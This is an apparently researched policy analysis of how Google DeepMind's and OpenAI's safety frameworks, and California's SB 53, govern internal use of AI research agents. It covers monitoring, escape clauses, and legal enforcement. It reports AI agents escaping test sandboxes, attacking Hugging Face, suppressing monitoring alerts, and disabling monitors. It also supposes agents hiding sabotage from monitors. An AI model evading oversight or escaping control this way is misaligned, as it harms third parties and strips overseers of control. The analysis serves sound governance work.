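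In July OpenAI moved its safety organisation back into research, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left. The reorganisation is less disputed but may matter more for internal use. Under Appendix B, the leader of the safety organisation shares responsibility with the SAG for making the framework work, and that leader now seems to sit within the part of the company that would benefit most from a capable research agent.

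About 90 people who work on AI responsibility at Google DeepMind were due to move in early September to Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concern that the group would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The group tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. Staff told managers they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

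That last objection is the most serious for internal use, since reviewers outside DeepMind could find out late that researchers have started using a new model. The move's effect on the group's independence is harder to judge. The group could find it easier to criticise the models once it no longer belongs to the organisation that builds them. But its new managers will also be responsible for Google's relations with governments, and may not welcome alarming findings. None of the group's reported work concerns AI research abilities, so the move may have little effect on who reviews a safety case for the ML research CCLs.

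Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence from Google after Demis Hassabis left as chief executive and nobody replaced him. If Google still uses the two DeepMind councils it named in version 2.0, they now operate in a lab with less power of its own.

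## How much discretion the wording leaves

Google's reviewers can approve a high-risk internal deployment once they judge the remaining risk "acceptable". OpenAI's leadership can approve a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither company says how small a risk must be to meet its standard, so a cautious reviewer and a relaxed one could both follow the text and reach opposite decisions.

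| Point | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The deployment adds no more than an "acceptable level" of likelihood of harm | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Number or confidence level | None, and no definition of "severe" | None for the risk, though severe harm has a definition in deaths and dollars |
| Verbs | "Will" for the risk assessment and safety case, "could" for the factors in them, "recommend" for security levels | "Must" and "require" for safeguards and security controls, "should" for the contents of the Safeguards Report |
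| Deadlines | Review before high-risk internal deployment; no time limits afterwards | Reports before deployment; no time limits afterwards |
| Publication about an internal-only deployment | None; Google "aims" to tell governments about some unmitigated risks | Results for "major deployments", which may not include internal ones |
| If the standard is not met | The deployment cannot start | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends changes, and leadership decides |

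### What counts as a small enough risk

The word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI's leadership decide how far to reduce a risk, although the company's standard sounds stricter because minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible. When OpenAI published version 2, it announced "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently" minimising a risk means in practice. These mostly concern method, and staff still choose the threshold each safeguard must meet.

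According to the glossary, Google DeepMind should bring the remaining risk within acceptable levels "as determined by" its capability thresholds. Those thresholds describe what a model can do, but none of them specifies how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose staff estimate that the 30 engineers' research agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm. A reviewer could not determine from either framework whether to accept that risk, or whether 1 in 100 would be too high. Both companies also judge each proposed deployment separately, and neither framework limits the combined risk. If a company approved 50 deployments in a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 1 in 100 each, it would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

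OpenAI is at least clear about which harms it means. Its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) includes harms where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a much lower bar than the thousands of casualties in its Preparedness Framework. These figures define how severe a harm must be, but not how unlikely OpenAI must make it.

OpenAI applied the standard to Astra, its first model with Critical capability, in September 2026. It declared that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release, and published some of its test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low.

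### Google's alternative to its recommended security

OpenAI requires its security controls, although its table lists them under the heading "guidelines". Google DeepMind only recommends its security levels. A model at an ML research Critical Capability Level (CCL) can go ahead if its weights have the recommended protection or if Google DeepMind "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate.

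This option covers internal use, because Google's security condition applies to every deployment and to further development. Google gives two examples of when it might use the option. One is when the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, which is irrelevant to a model that Google uses only internally. The other is when the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.

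Google does not say whose models it would use for that comparison. Suppose Google and two rivals each have a model that can automate AI research, and each protects it at Level 2+, well below the Level 4 that Google recommends. Each company could cite the other two as evidence that its own security is adequate, and none would have to improve. If Google means only its own models, the comparison is more reasonable, because it could save reviewers from repeating work. But a weak decision about one model could carry over to the next.

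Google DeepMind made the wording of its acceptance criteria slightly firmer in April 2026. Version 3.0 introduced the criteria with "if, for example", which left the company free to accept the risk on grounds it had not listed. Version 3.1 uses only "if". The edit made little difference to behavioural safeguards, because both versions separately required a review before the internal deployments they covered. It could have mattered more for security, but Google DeepMind kept the "otherwise assess" option and added that it could rely on mitigations "already in place".

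### Safeguards that depend on other companies

Google warns that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". It repeats the point for the automation CCL, where the recommended security is most expensive. The warning gives Google a reason to depart from a level that it only recommends, but it is not an exemption, since Google never says that it will use weaker security if its rivals do.

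The argument makes some sense for theft. A thief who wants a model that can do AI research will probably target the company with the worst security, so expensive protection at Google might just send the thief elsewhere, provided the other company's model is about as good.

The argument does not apply to a model that might misbehave inside Google, because a good monitor there prevents harm no matter what other companies do. In its overview, Google applies the same caveat to "certain mitigations" without naming them, so it is unclear whether they include monitoring.

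### Balancing safety with innovation

Google DeepMind writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation." This applies to every safeguard, including those for internal use.

The ability that makes a research model useful, though, also makes it dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A company short of computing power could run more experiments without the monitor, and those experiments are worth more when the agent is better at research. The incentive to cut back on monitoring is therefore strongest for the agents that most need it. Google's wording can also justify more monitoring, because a greater risk calls for stronger safeguards, but it includes no rule for how much innovation can outweigh how much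 risk.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's main escape clause is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, which lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It can then relax its own only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it announces the change, and it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate this.

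If OpenAI only has to stay more protective than a rival, its minimum standard falls whenever the rival's safeguards weaken. For example, if OpenAI's monitor has to catch 99% of attacks and the rival's catches 80%, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 81%. If the rival then fell to 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61%. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to prevent this. At 81%, 19 attacks in 100 would get through instead of one, which is a meaningful increase unless the attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model.

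That exception makes sense for misuse by customers, who can choose between companies. Sabotage by a misaligned agent inside OpenAI doesn't involve that choice, so any sabotage that OpenAI's monitor misses is extra harm. The condition on overall risk should therefore prevent OpenAI from using the exception to weaken its oversight of internal agents.

The clause in Section 4.3 could, however, weaken security controls, the only protection that OpenAI's main table requires for a model that is High only in self-improvement. Section 4.3 mentions only "safeguards", but the next section counts security controls as safeguards. If thieves could easily steal an equally capable research model from another developer, a theft from OpenAI might add little to the overall risk. OpenAI would find it hard to confirm how well a rival protects an unreleased model, and it would have to announce the change even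 if it affected only internal use.

However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without using section 4.3. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect their models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement. The SAG could find a safeguard sufficient partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge this publicly.

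### When safeguards fail after approval

Both companies make firmer commitments about starting a deployment than about stopping one. Suppose the logs show that the 30 engineers' agent got a change past its monitor. Google says only that it "may" update its safeguards and assessments in response to what it learns. OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. Neither company promises to suspend the agent, so the engineers could keep using it during the review. The FGF says more plainly that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough, but the FGF covers internal deployment only in some cases.

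OpenAI wrote a much more specific rule in August 2026. If its new monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and it covers all use of Astra with tools. It is not part of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could drop it without amending the framework.

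The public might not hear about such a failure. Google's framework does not require the company to publish anything about a particular model. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But reviewers who accept a safety case for internal use have already concluded that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so an approved internal deployment would not normally lead to a report unless Google reversed that conclusion. OpenAI promises to describe its safeguards when it publishes results for a model above High, but it may redact the details, and the promise covers only major deployments.

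### Who can change the rules

Google reviews its framework yearly to check whether the rules suit the risks and whether it has followed them. It promises to do so sooner if it has good reason to doubt either. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the findings and any new version. Google does not name these bodies, say that they must approve the changes, or promise to publish its findings on its own compliance.

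At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Leadership decides, as it does for deployments, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also promises to review the framework and "potentially" update it at least once a year. Version 2 was a year old in April 2026, but OpenAI could have kept this promise by reviewing the text without changing it.

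These rules let a company remove a requirement as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If the safety case for the 30 engineers were three months late, Google could stop listing the automation of AI research as an example of high-risk use. OpenAI's leadership could similarly raise the threshold for High capability. Neither framework requires public notice, a waiting period or the consent of anyone outside the company. The main deterrent is embarrassment, since critics compare each new version with the last.

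OpenAI has stricter rules for amending the FGF. Several senior staff may propose changes, including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI promises to present material changes to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish company, and to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days. It can still make a change before explaining it. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but that framework does not require the company to explain changes.

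### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For their safety frameworks, OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

The panel graded the frameworks on four indicators: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process. Its members graded against an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies, but each could weight the indicators differently. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, after Google's version 3.1 but before OpenAI announced its revision.

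The one-step gap between OpenAI's and Google's grades is weak evidence about internal use, because the grades also cover weapons, cyberattacks and everything else in the frameworks. The panel's recommendations are more useful. It advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards, and to end leadership's power to override the SAG. It credited Google with extending its framework to internal deployment, but found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives. It wanted both companies to make their thresholds measurable. More generally, the Future of Life Institute concluded that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

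Numerical thresholds alone would not fix this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic as unusual among AI companies in relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Yet the panel gave xAI's framework a D, and the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment. Google's rule that a risky internal deployment must wait for approval is more useful than a precise score that has no consequences.

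### Is the science too young for fixed rules?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI defend their flexibility by saying that the science of AI risk is immature. Google DeepMind says this is why its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also says it cannot always predict which safeguards future models will need, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI warns that many of the safeguards and tests it lists as examples need further research.

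They have a point about numerical limits. Nobody knows how often a capable research agent would try to sabotage the company using it, so an official limit of 1 in 10,000 would suggest a precision that no current test can provide. Fixed tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. A rule tied to a score on the old test would have been little use for comparing Astra with later models.

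But a company doesn't need a mature science of risk to name the people who approve a deployment, give notice before changing a rule, or suspend an agent while it investigates a failure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how specific such rules can be. METR wrote it as sample text for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI, and does not claim that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The developer runs at least a light set of tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, and before giving the model to new teams, adding tools, or using it to run significant internal operations. Under these rules, the 30 engineers would have to wait for new tests even if the company had never decided how much risk was acceptable.

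A company that is unsure what numerical pass marks to set could set them for one deployment at a time. OpenAI's staff already choose a pass mark for each safeguard. If OpenAI published these pass marks alongside its results, outsiders could check whether a monitor had met its pass mark, and OpenAI could still choose a different one for the next model.

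## Whether law makes the commitments enforceable

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can seek penalties from those that do not. A promise about internal use can therefore become a legal duty, but this is certain only if the promise appears in the document the company presents as its framework under the law. OpenAI has presented a document that covers internal use only in part, and Google DeepMind does not say in its framework whether that framework is meant to meet the law's requirement.

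### California's duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk from its frontier models. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ in later training would qualify, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The definition would exclude a research agent that was equally capable but trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

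The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This includes internal use, and an internal research agent falls under the Act because it might escape control or carry out an attack. The definition does not cover the risk that the agent will speed up AI research too much for anyone to oversee.

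The Act requires a framework to address ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Act does not define "extensively", so, as with Google's old phrase "large scale", it is unclear whether 30 engineers with 100 copies each would count.

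The Act sets no minimum standard for these commitments, so a company could comply by publishing a weak rule and following it. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. If Google's framework is binding, the state could enforce the company's rule that a high-risk internal deployment takes place "only after" review. Google's statement that it "may" update its safeguards after an incident would be much harder to enforce.

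SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to change its framework quietly. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither company commits to this in its main framework. However, the Act doesn't require advance notice, so a company could apparently drop a requirement, start a deployment that the requirement had prevented, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

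Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company skipped a promised review and its engineers used the model for 60 days, a court might count one violation or 60, making the maximum penalty either $1 million or $60 million.

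### What the state learns about internal use

The attorney general can't act on a broken commitment without finding out about it, and SB 53 keeps most information about internal use out of public view. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but the Act defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require one.

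A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Assembly's analysis lists this confidentiality among the concessions lawmakers made, because an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure.

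If the 30 engineers started using their research agent in January, the office might not hear of it until the end of March, and the Act gives the office no power to stop them. The word "any" also leaves a gap, because a company that never assessed the agent would have no assessment to summarise. The company might by then be breaking its own framework, but the office would receive no summary and would have no reason to expect one.

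Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Most categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury caused by stolen weights. The exception, which matters most for research agents, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that hid sabotage from its monitors could be reportable under this category if someone discovered the sabotage.

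OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 occurred when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the Act's disclosure and enforcement provisions, and that OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company asked California to extend the Act to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

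OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not an agent planting a flaw in OpenAI's own next model, because at that point only OpenAI is harmed. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal controls. This would do more to address sabotage, but only if the agent had to break through a control to commit it.

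Employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who tell the attorney general about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Act goes further here than Google's framework, which has no reporting channel of its own.

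These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the 30 engineers would probably not qualify, although they would be the first to notice the agent behaving strangely. Other California law still protects them if they report a violation.

### OpenAI's choice of document

OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), from May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, one that sometimes goes further than the law requires. Most of OpenAI's specific rules on internal use are in the Preparedness Framework, though a company may reasonably separate its legal duties from its ambitions.

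The FGF covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 is broader, because it gives that risk as one example of what a framework must address. If an employee used an unreleased model without safeguards to help design a biological weapon, the model wouldn't have circumvented oversight, but this would still be a catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general could argue that the FGF leaves out something the Act requires. OpenAI could answer that it only has to describe its approach, and that the FGF describes elsewhere how it screens staff and restricts access to unreleased models.

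When the FGF covers an internal model, it requires a written justification for accepting the risk. This is the closest thing OpenAI has to a legally enforceable safety case for internal use. If the 30 engineers' agent were covered and nobody had written the justification, OpenAI would be violating its own framework. A badly argued justification would be much harder to penalise, because the FGF sets no standard for the argument. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish the justification for a model it never releases.

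The Preparedness Framework's stricter clauses, such as the halt on development at Critical capability, do not appear in the FGF. California might still be able to enforce some of them. OpenAI writes in the FGF that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a court could treat the approval process in Appendix B, which the FGF refers to, as part of the framework that SB 53 requires. It could also decide that the Preparedness Framework is itself such a framework, because the Act's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. That seems less likely, since the Act requires "a" framework and OpenAI has said that the FGF is the one it means.

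The Act's ban on false statements is probably the better way to enforce the commitments. It applies to any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerns. If OpenAI announced that an internal deployment had met the Preparedness Framework when it hadn't, the state could act on the announcement. But if OpenAI failed to meet the framework and said nothing, the ban probably wouldn't apply. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

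### Google's unnamed legal framework

Google DeepMind does not identify version 3.1 of its framework as the document it relies on in California or Europe. Version 3.1's only mention of SB 53 is a link to a page by Anthropic, another AI company, in a footnote on sources that informed the framework.

Version 3.1 is still the most likely candidate. It covers most of the subjects that SB 53 lists, including internal use, outside experts, security for unreleased weights and internal governance. Google added the short governance section and the fuller account of risk management in April 2026, a few months after the Act took effect. The title of its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, a "Safety & Security Report", also resembles the EU's term for the reports it expects on individual models. However, Google describes no procedure for identifying critical safety incidents and refers only generally to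 detecting and reporting incidents in the areas its framework covers. OpenAI describes such a procedure in the FGF and names the national and international standards it draws on, as SB 53 requires.

If version 3.1 is the framework Google uses to comply with California law, its rule on internal use has more legal force in that state than any comparable commitment from OpenAI. If Google uses another document to comply, the rule may be no more binding than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

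| Commitment on internal use | Document | Could California enforce it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification that the risk is acceptable | OpenAI, FGF | Yes, for the internal uses it covers |
| Review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Possibly, because the FGF refers to Appendix B |
| Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use at High cybersecurity capability | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably only if OpenAI misled people about them |
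| Halt on development at Critical capability | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably only if OpenAI misled people about it |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk, with a safety case at a Critical Capability Level, before high-risk internal use | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes, if this is Google's framework under the Act |

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that both OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

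European law covers internal use of a model mainly when the company also sells that model. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's sample framework, require companies to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its first large training run. That period would include months of internal use before a release. But a recital in the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research agent that OpenAI or Google never released might fit that exclusion, though one could argue that an agent building the next product is essential to providing that product.

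METR's two drafts are a rough guide to how the European and Californian duties differ. The August 2025 version, based mainly on the EU code, has sections on reports for models going on the market. The November version, which added SB 53 as a source, also has a section on "internal use risk reports".

The FGF is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses for the EU, so the full text may contain firmer rules. In the summary, OpenAI writes that it will update its report on a model, as appropriate, if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This could matter for research agents, because giving a released model an account on the computers that train its successors could well meet that condition.

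New York's RAISE Act does not yet bind either company because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the amended law relies mostly on protocols that companies write themselves, so it is unlikely to settle how much evidence an internal deployment needs.

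### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It judged the model to be below High in self-improvement.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and therefore the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI had deployed the model, apparently without the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework's main table lists for large-scale internal use at High cybersecurity capability.

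OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It reads the clause as requiring the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

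Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, essentially that a company choose a plan and be honest about following it.

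The critics' reading fits the table better, because the table lists the safeguards without any condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape and disable its monitors. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It lacked definitive evidence about the model's cybersecurity capability, so it assumed the capability was High, yet it relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had treated both uncertainties the same way, it would have applied the safeguards.

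Even on the critics' reading, the allegation depends on facts that outsiders didn't have. The clause applies to large internal deployments, so the public release on its own would not show a breach. Proving one would require evidence of how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and which safeguards were in place at the time. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects honest statements about compliance but not a failure to comply, so it would do little to help OpenAI on the central charge.

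The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty over the model had followed by November. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time after its models had attacked Hugging Face. A similar allegation would now be harder to bring under SB 53. In February, the critics treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and in the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the clause meant, not whether the law applied to it. Three months later, OpenAI named the FGF, which does not contain the disputed clause, as its legal framework.

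### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, over the Hugging Face attack, using older and broader laws. The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

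Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its public safeguards when it experiments with models. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, 27 of which it had publicly disclosed.

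Some of the allegations concern internal deployment directly. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

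The case relies on OpenAI's promises, though not clearly on either framework. Bonta accuses the company of failing to follow "its own internal policies" and of misleading the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, but he names neither the Preparedness Framework nor the FGF in the opening allegations. The FGF would still be useful evidence, because OpenAI writes there that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default" (limits on outgoing connections) and monitors its environments continuously. OpenAI could respond that these are general descriptions and that a default allows exceptions.

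The Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages over SB 53 for the state. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a misleading promise can violate it whether or not the promise appears in a company's SB 53 framework. The Preparedness Framework may therefore be easier to enforce as a public promise than as a safety plan. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework, while Bonta is also seeking orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained and surrender of any resulting profits.

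The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), too little to affect OpenAI much. If it counted a separate violation by both defendants for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. A court order about how OpenAI tests and monitors its models could matter more than either sum, because it would bind the company even if OpenAI rewrote both frameworks.

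Google faces a related claim in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the groups can't seek penalties under it and are asking for a court order under the Unfair Competition Law instead. Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. It will be difficult to show this if the practice is a missing safety review for a model that never left the company.

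## How Google has applied its rule to Gemini models

Google requires a safety case before high-risk internal use of a model only if the model has reached one of two ML research Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its published findings put its Gemini models below both levels, so the requirement has probably never applied. Yet Google already seems to use AI in high-risk ways. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, agents at Google DeepMind plan and evaluate some of the experiments for the next Gemini model and control part of the company's computing power. This closely resembles the automation of ML research, which Google gives as an example of high-risk use.

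| Model | Evidence on ML research | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Average of 1.04 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human-written solution | Below the alert threshold; neither CCL reached |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | The Gemini 3 Pro results, because 3 Flash was less capable | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Average of 1.27 on RE-Bench | Below the alert threshold; neither CCL reached |
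| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | A "holistic" assessment of ML research risks | No significant end-to-end acceleration; some parts automated, with people still involved |

### Scores above the human solution

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google relied on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google left out two tasks that need internet access. On each of the other five, the model had 16 two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total. Google counted the best attempt on four tasks and the average on the fifth, where the model couldn't see its scores and so couldn't have chosen its best result. To estimate the uncertainty, Google ran each task 24 times and repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs.

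Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its average of 1.04 means it slightly beat the human-written solutions overall. Google still described the result as "substantially below" its alert threshold, the warning level before a CCL.

Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which gives it more time to reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) highlights one task, speeding up a program for fine-tuning another model. Gemini cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google counts this as double the human score. If the average covers the same five tasks with equal weight, the other four averaged about 1.09 ((5 × 1.27 − 2) ÷ 4), so this task accounted for about three quarters of the model's lead over the human solutions.

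A model can beat those solutions without being able to do all of a researcher's job, because RE-Bench tasks have a clear goal and a score, whereas a research team also has to decide which problems are worth working on. Google argues that these tasks are only a narrow part of AI research, so a model that does poorly on them is unlikely to speed up the whole. This argument is sound for low scores, but it doesn't cover a model that beats the human solution. Google must have set its alert threshold above 1.27, but it gave no figure for either model, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to it.

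Google relies on that gap as a safety buffer until the next round of tests, so its size matters. The average on RE-Bench rose by 0.23 between November and February, and other measures of coding ability soon rose much faster. In July, the cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results because the Flash model was less capable. Google could hardly have relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the same way for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

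### How Google read its acceleration threshold

Google's acceleration CCL, as worded, covers only a model that has already sped up AI progress. Google took a better approach with Gemini 3 Pro by using RE-Bench to judge what the model could do, which Google can test before internal use. It reasoned that a model below the warning level for automation was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating" progress.

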